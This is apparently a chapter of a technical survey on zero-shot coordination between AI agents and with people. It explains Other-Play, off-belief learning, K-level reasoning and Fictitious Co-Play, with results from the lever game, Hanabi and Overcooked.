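Agents trained together through self-play pick one of the nine levers worth 1 point, because they can always match there. The nine levers are interchangeable, so agents from two separate runs match with probability 1/9 and score about 0.11 points on average.

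Under Other-Play, let $p$ be the probability that the policy pulls the 0.9 lever. The symmetries shuffle the nine identical levers, so the partner's remaining probability spreads evenly over them. The objective becomes

$$J_{OP} = 0.9p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}.$$

This equals 0.11 when $p = 0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when $p = 1$. When Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random seeds, the Other-Play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and matched one another in the test. Treutlein and colleagues note that an agent trained as a best response to a collection of self-play agents would not learn to pull this lever. Its partners would never pull the 0.9 lever, so the agent would choose at random among the other nine.

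Whether the 0.9 lever is the better choice also depends on the partner. If the partner pulls it with probability $q$ and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, pulling the 0.9 lever earns an average reward of $0.9q$, while pulling any other lever earns $(1-q)/9$. The 0.9 lever is better only when $q$ exceeds $1/9.1$, or about 11 per cent. A partner who picks among all ten levers at random pulls it 10 per cent of the time, just below that threshold.

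### Hanabi with agents and with people

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used only the 120 symmetries that come from relabelling the colours. They added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading self-play method for the game. They also tried an auxiliary task, in which the network learned to predict whether each of its own cards was playable, discardable or unknown. Using SAD with or without each of these additions gave four combinations, and they trained twelve agents for each combination, three with each of four network designs.

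| Training | Score with itself | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play while barely reducing self-play performance. The auxiliary task, which is unrelated to symmetry, improved cross-play slightly more than Other-Play did when each was used alone. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about their cards.

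Shuffling the colours eliminates codes that depend on a particular colour. For example, one SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Shuffling doesn't eliminate codes that treat all colours alike, and one of the Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but incompatible codes of this second kind appeared as the networks grew more complicated.

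Hu and colleagues tested the agents with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost by running out of lives |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play agent | 15.75 | 45% |
| Self-play agent | 9.15 | 85% |

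The Other-Play agent got the higher score on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three ($p = 0.004$). However, Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points when they lost all three lives, while the official rules give them zero. Only eleven of the Other-Play games and three of the self-play games ran to the end. Even if every finished game had been perfect, the averages under the official rules would have been only 13.75 and 3.75. Other-Play would still have the advantage, but neither agent would look like a reliable teammate.

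Unlike the self-play agents that failed in cross-play, the one in this test averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, yet it scored only 9.15 with people. High cross-play scores may be necessary for playing well with people, as Hu and colleagues suggest, but they are not sufficient.

The Other-Play agent also did not score notably higher with people than programs with hand-written rules, which had already averaged about 15 points in larger experiments. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on the website Hanab.live, though those players may have been more experienced and lost games may have been scored differently. Twenty games per agent is a small sample. A Hanabi test in 2025 measured Other-Play again, with human proxies instead of people.

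### People preferred the partner with human conventions

In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues compared Other-Play with SmartBot, the strongest rule-based program in self-play, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Their 29 participants played three games with each agent without knowing which was which, and the researchers varied the order. The participants answered questions after each game and compared the two agents at the end.

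The researchers expected people to do better with Other-Play and to prefer it. They found no significant difference in score ($p = 0.709$), although this doesn't show that the agents were equally good. Scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second, which suggests people were adapting.

In the final comparison, participants significantly favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about preference, trust, understanding, reliability and skill. They were evenly split only on the question about mental workload. Three participants expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot even though they had reached 24 points with Other-Play, one of them twice. One of the three had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

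The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced gave Other-Play much worse marks than the ten novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. One participant complained that the Other-Play agent ignored hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with a partner whose moves they can't interpret. They also point out that Other-Play assumes a partner trained for zero-shot coordination, whereas people who play Hanabi often agree on conventions before a game and discuss their mistakes afterwards.

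*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes SmartBot as using common human conventions, which means its programmer had given it an advantage by putting knowledge about people into its rules. SmartBot counts as data-free because it hadn't learned from recorded games, but the comparison still favoured an agent with human conventions over one that had to invent its own. With only two agents, the study can't separate the effect of those conventions from other differences, such as how consistently each agent played.

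*In Pursuit Of Predictive Models Of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* reports a larger experiment, with 241 people, in which the final score was also a poor predictor of which agents people preferred. Better predictors included the diversity of an agent's actions and how well it played with other artificial agents. Cross-play may therefore help designers predict which agents people will like, even where it is a poor predictor of how many points people and agents will score together.

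### Why relabelling doesn't always leave one policy

Hu and colleagues argued that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better than by using it too. The argument assumes that all runs of Other-Play find the same best policy, apart from labels. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this can be false in a game with only two levers.

In the label-free coordination problem, each designer receives a copy of the task with randomly shuffled labels, trains a full team on it, and keeps one agent. An organiser then translates the agents' policies back to a common set of labels and has them play together. The goal is to find the learning algorithm with the highest average score when every designer uses it.

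In the two-lever game, the players choose twice, scoring 1 each time they match and −1 each time they don't. After the first round, they see what the other chose. Since the levers are identical, the players can only guess in the first round. If they fail to match, they guess again. If they match, they can match again in two equally good ways, by both repeating their choice or by both switching to the other lever.

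The first round is worth 0 on average. Half the time the players match, and then score another 1 in the second round; otherwise, the second round is worth 0 on average. Both the "repeat" policy and the "switch" policy are therefore worth

$$0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.5.$$

But if a repeater meets a switcher, they fail to match in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and their expected score is −0.5. Other-Play makes each policy compatible with relabelled versions of itself. Swapping the names of the levers changes neither policy, so training with Other-Play doesn't make the two compatible with each other.

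In 320 training runs, 51 per cent of the agents learned one policy and 49 per cent the other. Their average cross-play score was −0.03. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the same problem contributes to the gap of more than 8 points between the self-play and cross-play scores of the basic version of Other-Play in Hanabi.

The ambiguity disappears with ten levers. Once the players match on a lever, its history sets it apart from the other nine, so repeating it is the only way to be sure of another match. A small change to a task can determine whether its structure points to a single convention.

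For games where several policies tie, Treutlein and colleagues proposed a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several Other-Play agents, gives each policy a number and keeps the policy with the highest one. The numbers come from a neural network with random weights, which all the designers share. Each game the policy plays is first rewritten to remove the labels, so that the first lever anyone pulls becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and so on. The network then assigns each game a number, and the policy's number is the average. These numbers don't measure how good a policy is, but every designer's copy of the network gives the same ranking.

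Choosing between two candidate policies raised the average cross-play score to 0.14, among four to 0.48, and among eight to 0.50, the best possible. The researchers also proved that Other-Play with an ideal tie-breaking rule solves the label-free problem. They considered this a reason to reject their own statement of the problem, because designers who can agree on a random network have indirectly agreed on an arbitrary convention.

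It wouldn't help with a person, who doesn't have the network. Treutlein and colleagues think that repeating a successful choice is the more reasonable policy, but only 4 of the 20 random networks they tried selected it. A rule that favours simple behaviour might select it more reliably, and people might follow the same rule without any agreement. The paper doesn't test this guess about people.

In another of Treutlein and colleagues' games, no tie-breaking rule can produce the behaviour they want, which is for both players to guess again if they fail to match at first. One player has an extra job in the final round, which makes the players distinguishable. After a failed match, the best Other-Play policies always have one particular player change levers while the other stays put, although nothing in the task makes either player the natural one to move. Guessing again scores less, so an algorithm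 that solves the label-free problem can't learn to do it.

They proposed letting designers agree only on general ideas, not on random seeds, parameters or code. They admitted that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

### Building symmetry into the network, and learning new symmetries

In Other-Play, the network learns from many relabelled games that the colours are interchangeable. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) builds this into the network itself. A network is equivariant if relabelling its input relabels its output in the same way. If it plays a card in response to a hint about red, it must play the corresponding card in response to the corresponding hint about blue.

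They get this by averaging. Given a set $G$ of relabellings and any network $\psi$, they define

$$S(\psi)(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\, \psi(L_g x).$$

Here $L_g$ relabels the situation $x$, the network processes the relabelled version, and $K_g^{-1}$ translates the output back. The set of relabellings must be closed, meaning that applying one after another always gives a relabelling in the set. Relabelling $x$ beforehand then only rearranges the terms of the sum, and the averaged output is relabelled to match.

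Using all 120 colour relabellings would take a lot of computation, so the researchers used sets of 5 and 10. Agents that trained and played with the set of 10 averaged 16.08 in cross-play, compared with 15.32 for the original Other-Play agents. That gain is uncertain, given standard errors of 0.42 and 0.65, but the share of games lost by running out of lives fell from 30.8 to 19.7 per cent.

The averaging also works on agents that have already finished training. It raised the cross-play score of the original Other-Play agents to 16.48, so they had evidently not fully learned to treat the colours alike. The SAD agents gained about as much, but only went from 2.52 to 3.61. If a network behaves very differently for each labelling, averaging its responses can produce nearly random play.

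Equivariant networks still need a designer to supply the symmetries. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, removed that requirement and widened the definition of a symmetry. An expected-return symmetry may change the rules of the task, as long as it turns every policy that is optimal in self-play into another optimal one. The definition covers only policies that occasionally try every action, so that it also constrains behaviour in unusual situations. All ordinary symmetries satisfy it, but so do others. Suppose players can match in two ways that lead to the same total reward by different paths. Swapping the two choices changes what happens next, so it isn't a symmetry of the task, but a team does equally well with either choice.

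The agent learns these symmetries by playing. In Hanabi, each designer's program first trained six teams by ordinary self-play and drew 64 random swaps of two actions. For each swap, it trained another network to relabel the observations so that the six teams still scored as highly as possible under the new labels. It kept the eleven transformations that best preserved the score and used them to train a new agent with Other-Play. Each population in the comparison had five agents.

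| Training in Hanabi | Score with itself | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-Play with all 120 colour relabellings | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned transformations | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The result supports the researchers' claim that good policies can be incompatible in more ways than the names of colours. (The score of 8.61 isn't comparable with the 15.32 that Hu and colleagues reported, because the underlying learning algorithm was different.)

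The method looks less impressive in Overcooked V2, a newer version of the kitchen game in which players have different information. In the one kitchen tested, the average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but agents' score with their own training partners fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank mostly because the agents became worse with familiar partners. The learned symmetries also don't solve the two-lever game, since no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch". These experiments paired only artificial agents.

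### The labels that people share

People can tell levers apart because one is on the left, is red, or has the number 1 on it, and Schelling's respondents coordinated using this kind of detail. Hu and colleagues assume that players share no such labels, so the objection doesn't show that Other-Play fails at the problem they designed it for. But it does give a reason to doubt that a solution to that problem will also work with human partners.

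When a convention already exists, an agent that refuses to choose between symmetric options can do worse than one that chooses arbitrarily. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Suppose two cars score 1 if they choose the same side, 0.9 if both slow down, and 0 otherwise. Left and right are symmetric, so under Other-Play choosing a side has an expected score of 0.5, and the agent slows down instead. It scores 0.9 with another Other-Play car but 0 with a local driver who always keeps left. Ordinary self-play would learn to keep left in half its runs, so it would average 0.5 with that driver. An agent with one bit of information, which side local drivers keep to, would score 1.

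A designer can adapt Other-Play by taking left and right off the list of symmetries. This lets the agent choose a side, but it may choose the wrong one, so the designer must also indicate which side to choose, for instance with a small extra reward for keeping left. Both steps require knowing something about the local people. Expected-return symmetries make this harder to control, because the program finds the symmetries itself. If people coordinate by taking the path that gives a reward sooner, a method that treats both paths as interchangeable will prevent the agent from using that difference.

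But people don't always rely on labels. Eleven of Schelling's fifteen map-readers chose the single house over the many crossroads, as Other-Play would have done. If the same share of people pulled the 0.9 lever, an agent that pulled it would average 0.66 points with them, while no other lever could average more than 0.27. Other-Play would do no better than guessing between heads and tails, since neither is unique, but most of Schelling's respondents said heads. These puzzles are only an analogy for the lever game, since people may avoid a lever that scores less, and none of these studies had people play the game.

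In Hanabi, ignoring the colours probably does little harm. People who play a card because a teammate singled it out do so whatever its colour, and Other-Play permits a rule like that. The difficulty is with conventions that the colour symmetries don't affect, such as which card a hint refers to and whether it means "play" or "save". Other-Play can produce versions of these that no person would guess, as it did in the agent with the fifth-card code. An agent needs some other reason to prefer the meanings people use, and the most obvious candidate is the literal content of the hint.

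## 2021–2022: training agents to read actions literally first

In Hanabi, the literal content of a hint is what the rules guarantee. If a player points out a teammate's green card, the card is green, whatever habits the two players have. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) asked whether an agent could play well using only this information and count on its partner to do the same. Their method first trains such an agent, then adds conventions in stages so that separate training runs should arrive at the same ones. It uses no recordings of human play and, unlike Other-Play, no list of the game's symmetries.

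### One policy for the past and another for the future

In self-play, an agent uses its current policy both to interpret its partner's earlier moves and to predict how the partner will respond next. This can produce private codes. If one player happens to hint red slightly more often when the partner should discard, the partner does better by discarding after a red hint. The red hint then becomes more useful as a signal to discard, so the first player uses it more.

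Off-belief learning breaks the loop by using two policies. The agent interprets past actions as if a fixed base policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, and assumes that from now on everyone will follow $\pi_1$, the policy it is learning.

Let $h$ be everything the agent has seen and done so far, and let $\tau$ be a possible full history of the game, including the cards the agent can't see. The belief $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid h)$ is the probability of $\tau$ given $h$ if all players had followed $\pi_0$. The value of the agent's position is then

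$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right],$$

where $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the expected score from $\tau$ onwards if everyone follows $\pi_1$. The value of a single action $a$, written $Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid h)$, is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, averaged over the same belief. These values determine the new policy:

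$$\pi_1(a \mid h) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid h)/T\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a' \mid h)/T\right)}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the policy favours the best action. When $T$ is near zero, the policy almost always takes the best action, choosing evenly among any that tie.

The partner follows the same rule, so on its turn it will treat the agent's current action as if $\pi_0$ had chosen it. The agent plans with this in mind. It can still give a hint to help the partner, but the hint can help only through what the partner will learn by reading it that way.

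### Why a random base leaves only the literal meaning

By Bayes' rule, the belief is proportional to

$$P(\tau) \prod_t P(o_t \mid \tau)\, \pi_0(a_t \mid \tau_t),$$

where $P(\tau)$ is the prior probability of the history, $o_t$ is what the agent observed at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action its partner took after the partner's own history $\tau_t$. If $\pi_0$ chooses uniformly at random, it gives $a_t$ the same probability whatever cards the players hold. The last factor is then equal for every $\tau$ and cancels out. The observations remain, so a green card is still green, but the partner's decision to mention green reveals nothing more.

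Hu and colleagues prove that with such a base, as $T$ approaches zero, the method yields the best grounded policy, meaning the best policy that infers from a partner's actions only what the rules guarantee they reveal. Any base policy that ignores private information, uniform or not, gives the same result because its action probabilities cancel in the same way.

They demonstrate this in a small game. Alice sees a pet, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, but Bob doesn't. Alice can turn a light on, leave it off, quit and score 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too. If she doesn't quit, Bob can guess the pet, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or quit and score 0.5.

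Agents trained by self-play signaled with the light, which carried no penalty. "On" meant cat in some runs and dog in others. Alice and Bob from the same run scored 10. When the researchers paired players from ten separate runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest −10, so the average was close to zero.

With a random base, Bob can't learn anything from the light. Alice can work out what each of her options is worth:

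| Alice's choice | Bob's best response | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Light on or off | Both pets remain equally likely, so a guess is worth 0 on average; he quits for 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quit | None | 1 |
| Remove the barrier | He sees the pet and guesses correctly | −5 + 10 = 5 |

Alice therefore removes the barrier, and agents from all ten runs scored 5 when paired with one another. That is half the highest possible score, but the agents never misunderstood a partner.

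The researchers also tried a cognitive hierarchy, an idea from behavioural economics in which the lowest-level players act at random and players at each higher level play a best response to those below them. An Alice who expects a random Bob has no reason to give up 5 points to show him the pet, since he won't use the information, so she quits. Agents at higher levels immediately learned incompatible light codes. In theory, an Alice at the next level could score 5 by showing the pet to a Bob who had learned to use what he saw, but the trained agents never found this solution. Off-belief learning finds it at the first level because Alice treats only Bob's past actions as random and expects him to act sensibly once he has seen the pet.

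### The uniqueness theorem

In theory, off-belief learning has exactly one solution, $\pi_1$, if the game has a maximum length, players act one at a time, and all designers use the same base policy and the same temperature above zero.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. Nothing follows the final action, so its value depends only on the rewards and on a belief that comes from $\pi_0$. The temperature formula turns those values into a single set of probabilities. One move earlier, the belief still comes from $\pi_0$ and the later probabilities are already determined, so again only one set of probabilities is possible. The argument fails for self-play because the right final move depends on what earlier moves meant, and the right earlier move depends on how the partner will react to it.

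If two designers each compute $\pi_1$ exactly, their agents score as much together as either does with a copy of itself. A second theorem limits how much worse $\pi_1$ can be than the base:

$$J(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_0) - \frac{t_{\max} T}{e},$$

where $J$ is the self-play score, $t_{\max}$ is the maximum number of moves and $e \approx 2.718$. For a game of 80 moves and $T = 0.01$, the last term is about 0.3 points. The new policy isn't necessarily an equilibrium, because a player could often do better by reading more into a partner's moves. However, if a designer keeps replacing the base with the result until the policy stops changing, the final policy is an equilibrium to within the same small term.

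The condition that players take turns excludes the drivers' game and any kitchen in which two cooks move at once. In a game with a single simultaneous move, the players have no past actions to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either side of the road. Hu and colleagues suggest letting one player choose first and hiding that choice from the other, although they note that the order may affect the policy. If the base policy is random, the second driver thinks the first is equally likely to be on either side and picks a side at random. The first driver has no reason to prefer a side either, so they match half the time. If the base policy always kept left, both drivers would learn to keep left.

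In the lever game, the same conversion doesn't find Other-Play's answer, which is to pull the lever worth 0.9. A second player who thinks the first pulled one of the ten levers at random expects 0.1 points from each lever worth 1 and only 0.09 from the lever worth 0.9. This player therefore avoids the 0.9 lever, so the first player does too, and they score 0.11 on average instead of 0.9. Higher levels also avoid it, because each one assumes that its partner did. Reading actions literally doesn't help when players can't see each other's actions and have to choose an option because it is unique.

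### Training with imagined hands

Hanabi has too many histories to solve the equations directly. Hu and colleagues let the new policy play the games, rather than having the base policy play up to the point where the agent starts learning, because random players rarely reach the positions that matter to good ones. They then corrected the new policy's beliefs with a second neural network, the belief model, which learns from games played by $\pi_0$ to predict the cards in a player's own hand, one by one, from oldest to newest.

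Training then uses what the researchers call fictitious transitions:

1. The agent chooses an action in the real game.
2. The belief model deals the agent an imagined hand that would be plausible if $\pi_0$ had made all the earlier moves.
3. The program carries out the same action in a copy of the game with the imagined hand.
4. The partner responds in the copy, using the current version of $\pi_1$.
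5. The program adds up the rewards from these two moves and the estimated value of the agent's best next action in the copy. It then adjusts its estimate for the original action towards that total.

The target is $r'_t + r'_{t+1} + \max_a Q(a \mid h'_{t+2})$, where primes mark what happens in the copy. The real game continues with the real cards.

The imagined hand prevents codes from being rewarded. Suppose a partner starts hinting red whenever the agent's oldest card is playable. In the real games, the agent would benefit from playing that card after the hint. The imagined hands don't contain this pattern, because a random partner wouldn't produce it, so the agent never learns to respond to it. The researchers point out that giving a self-play agent the grounded beliefs as an extra input wouldn't work, since the agents could still develop conventions and those inputs would lose their meaning.

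### How conventions build up in Hanabi

The policy trained from a random base is level 1. To get level 2, the researchers use level 1 as the new base, train a new belief model on its games and repeat the procedure. Level 3 starts from level 2, and so on.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this creates meaning. Suppose a third of the green cards that a player might be holding are playable. After a hint that a card is green, a level-1 agent still puts the chance that it is playable at one in three. Now suppose that level-1 players, who hint in order to be useful, give this hint 60 per cent of the time when the card is playable and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. A level-2 agent that knows this puts the chance at

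$$\frac{\frac{1}{3} \times 0.6}{\frac{1}{3} \times 0.6 + \frac{2}{3} \times 0.1} = 0.75.$$

It may therefore play the card. A level-3 agent can count on partners to do this when it gives hints. When a partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent can also infer that the partner probably has information that the move is bad.

Hu and colleagues traced the trained agents' conventions to the order in which level 1 gives hints. When a card needs two hints, level 1 first hints the colour or the number, whichever is more likely to tell its partner that some card is playable. The next belief model learns this pattern, and the next policy uses it to convey more than a hint's literal content. Every run starts from the same level 1, apart from training noise, so every run should build the same conventions in the same order.

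The researchers trained each level five times and tested every pairing over 5,000 two-player games. They also tested the agents with three unfamiliar partners. Clone Bot, a human proxy, learned by behavioural cloning from 240,954 games on the website Board Game Arena. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that mostly hints numbers. Color Bot mostly hints colours, because the researchers gave it extra reward for doing so early in training.

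| Agent | With itself | Cross-play | Clone Bot | Rank Bot | Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

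(Other-Play does well with Rank Bot because Rank Bot came from one of the Other-Play runs.)

Level 1 averages almost 21 points without using any conventions. In more than 60 per cent of its plays, it knows both the colour and the number of the card. In about another 28 per cent it knows only the number, but the researchers found that these cards were safe to play whatever their colour. Late in the game, it also gambles on cards it knows nothing about when losing a life would not end the game.

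The comparison between level 1 and Other-Play is the strongest evidence for starting from literal meanings. Level 1 scores about 3 points less than Other-Play in self-play but 5 points more with Clone Bot, the human proxy, so that advantage can't come from being the better player. The gains at higher levels are harder to interpret. Between levels 1 and 4, the score with Clone Bot rises by 3.20 points and the score in self-play by 3.18. The agents may have moved closer to human conventions, or they may have become more skilled, which would help with almost any reasonable partner. As further evidence of a resemblance, the researchers report that level 4, like Clone Bot but unlike Rank Bot and Color Bot, relies about equally on colours and numbers when it decides to play a card.

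Adding levels didn't improve the score with every partner. The score with Rank Bot fell after level 2, while the score with Color Bot kept rising. In three-player games, level 4 did best in cross-play, with 23.02 points compared with 17.36 for Other-Play. Level 2 had the highest score with Clone Bot in those games, at 14.09, but its lead over levels 3 and 4 was smaller than the margin of error.

The results also depart slightly from the theorem. In the two-player table, the gap between self-play and cross-play grows from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4. In the game with the pet, higher levels from different runs stopped agreeing altogether. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations that rarely occur in training. Level 1 hardly ever uses the light, so a few chance examples can make the light seem meaningful, and the next level then learns from that false pattern. They suggest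 using a higher temperature or stronger regularisation.

Clone Bot averaged 21.01 points when paired with itself, over 4 points more than any off-belief agent averaged with Clone Bot. The researchers described their results as state of the art in human-AI coordination, but no people took part in the experiment.

### Training all levels of a hierarchy at once

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, used an older idea, a hierarchy of agents in which level 0 plays at random and each level $k$ is a best response to level $k-1$ alone. Unlike off-belief learning, K-level reasoning assumes that the partner's past and future moves come from the same policy. Level 1 therefore reads its partner's moves literally but also expects the partner to keep playing at random, and it averages only about 4 points when paired with a copy of itself.

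The usual way to build such a hierarchy is to train one level until it is good, freeze it, and start the next. In Hanabi, this reintroduced private codes. A level-5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It ran out of lives in 0.4 per cent of games with its training partner and in about 20 per cent with the others, though the second figure varied greatly between runs. In over 90 per cent of the lost games, the agent had rated its fatal play as good and the safe alternatives as bad, which suggests it was in situations it had never learned to judge.

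Cui and colleagues instead trained all five levels at the same time for 24 hours, regularly sending each level the latest version of its partner. They also trained an agent as a best response to the whole hierarchy. It played about 37 per cent of its games with level 5, 37 per cent with level 4, 18 per cent with level 3, and the rest with lower levels.

| Training | With itself | Cross-play | Clone Bot |
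|---|---|---|---|
| One level at a time, level 5 | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| All at once, level 1 | 3.95 | 4.55 | 3.70 |
| All at once, level 2 | 14.97 | 15.67 | 9.95 |
| All at once, level 3 | 20.00 | 20.67 | 13.38 |
| All at once, level 4 | 21.28 | 21.05 | 14.09 |
| All at once, level 5 | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Best response to the whole hierarchy | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

Much of the improvement comes from training each level with a partner that is still learning. Every network acts almost at random at first and becomes more predictable as it learns, so each level meets many versions of the level below and a wider range of situations. This also makes codes harder to learn, because a signal that one version uses may mean nothing in the next. To check this, the researchers trained one belief model on games by the finished level 1 and another on games by ten versions saved during training.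 The average prediction error was 1.58 for the finished version and 1.70 for the mixture, so a partner's actions revealed less about the hidden cards when the versions varied. That pushes the agent towards the literal content of hints, though the method doesn't require it to keep reading them literally.

The researchers called 16.59 a new best score with Clone Bot, and listed level 4 of off-belief learning at 16.00. The original off-belief paper reports 16.76, so the two methods are probably about equal on this measure. K-level reasoning is easier to run because it doesn't need a simulator that can restart a game from an imagined hand. A variant that trained each level with a mixture of all lower levels scored lower, at 14.59, probably because many of its partners were weak players whose hints it couldn't rely on.

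### Agreement without a grounded start

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Off-Team Learning* that the belief model in off-belief learning has to interpret positions unlike the ones it learned from. Their variant trains on positions from games between the agent and a different, fixed policy, and it raised the two-player cross-play score to 24.30.

A much simpler method does slightly better than off-belief learning. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used ordinary self-play with a larger bonus for entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are. After training, the agent always takes the action to which its policy gives the highest probability. They proved that with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of this training leads from any starting point to the same policy, which treats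 symmetric options alike. In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight on the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45. Their own six-level version of off-belief learning scored 24.30 and took more than 240 hours per run, compared with more than 40 for the simpler method.

The entropy bonus has a weakness that off-belief learning should avoid. Forkel and colleagues changed the pet game so that removing the barrier took 8 points off the score and Bob got 1 point for quitting. Showing Bob the pet was then worth 2 points in total, more than the 1 point Alice got by quitting. But when the bonus was large enough to stop the agents from using the light as a code, Bob's guesses were so random during training that Alice learned to quit. An Alice trained with off-belief learning at a low temperature would expect Bob to name the pet he saw, so she would remove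 the barrier.

In Hanabi, at least, separately trained agents can now agree almost perfectly without starting from literal meanings, so high cross-play is no longer a reason to prefer off-belief learning. Its conventions may still suit people better, but these comparisons of artificial agents can't test that.

Most of these cross-play tests also pair agents trained by the same program with different random seeds, whereas in strict zero-shot coordination each designer writes their own program. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of Other-Play with different technical details and kept the 11 that played competently in Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Agents from the same version scored an average of 4.89 together, and agents from different versions 4.85. The researchers didn't test off-belief learning,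 where independently written belief models could introduce further differences.

### What the designers supply

Off-belief learning and K-level reasoning use no human data, but their designers still affect the conventions by choosing the base policy, the temperature, the number of levels and, in simultaneous games, the order of play. A uniformly random base policy is the easiest of these choices to defend, since it builds in no assumptions about what people mean by their actions, and any other base policy that ignores private information would lead to the same level 1.

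The number of levels is a more open choice. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which people reason only a few steps about one another, and fewer still when they expect an inexperienced partner. These findings about people give a designer a reason to stop early, but they don't determine the exact level. Choosing the level that scores best with Clone Bot would mean using level 4 in two-player games and level 2 in three-player games, but it would also bring in a little information about people.

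Cui and colleagues defend working without human data by arguing that a model fitted to people's play can produce human-like behaviour without explaining the principles behind it. Off-belief learning offers an explanation, in which people start with what a hint literally reveals, notice that helpful partners choose their hints, and build further meanings on top. Clone Bot's scores are only indirect evidence for this explanation, because people might reach the same habits in another way, such as from experience of conversation, and might build different meanings on the same literal base.

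Hu and colleagues name two human habits that their method doesn't produce. People playing Hanabi try to discard as predictably as possible, so that even a teammate who understands the game differently can anticipate which card they will discard. They also adapt to each other during a game and can establish a new convention before it ends.

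## From 2021: training with many simulated partners

Off-belief learning is meant to lead every agent to the same convention. Another approach is to train an agent with many partners that have different conventions. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this in Overcooked, using only simulated partners, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. In a test with people, their agent did better than one trained with a human clone. Most later work on their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has aimed to make the simulated partners more varied. How well the approach works depends on whether any of those partners play similarly to people.

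### How Fictitious Co-Play works

The program first trains 32 agents by ordinary self-play, each starting from a different random network. Because the runs are separate, some agents may learn to go clockwise around a kitchen and others anticlockwise. The program saves three versions, or checkpoints, of each agent: the untrained network, the version that earned about half the final score, and the finished agent. This gives a pool of 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill.

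These partners then stop learning, and a new agent trains with partners drawn at random from the pool. If $\pi_i^c$ is checkpoint $c$ of agent $i$, the new agent maximises its average score with all of them:

$$J_{FCP}(\pi) = \frac{1}{3N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{c=1}^{3} J(\pi, \pi_i^c), \qquad N = 32.$$

The partners can't adjust to the new agent, so the agent has to adjust to them. Its network has a memory, which lets it detect which way a partner is going and follow.

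Strouse and colleagues tested which kind of variety mattered by changing the pool of simulated partners. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in games of 540 steps.

| Training partners | With a human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three checkpoints | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents only, four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
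| All three checkpoints, four network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

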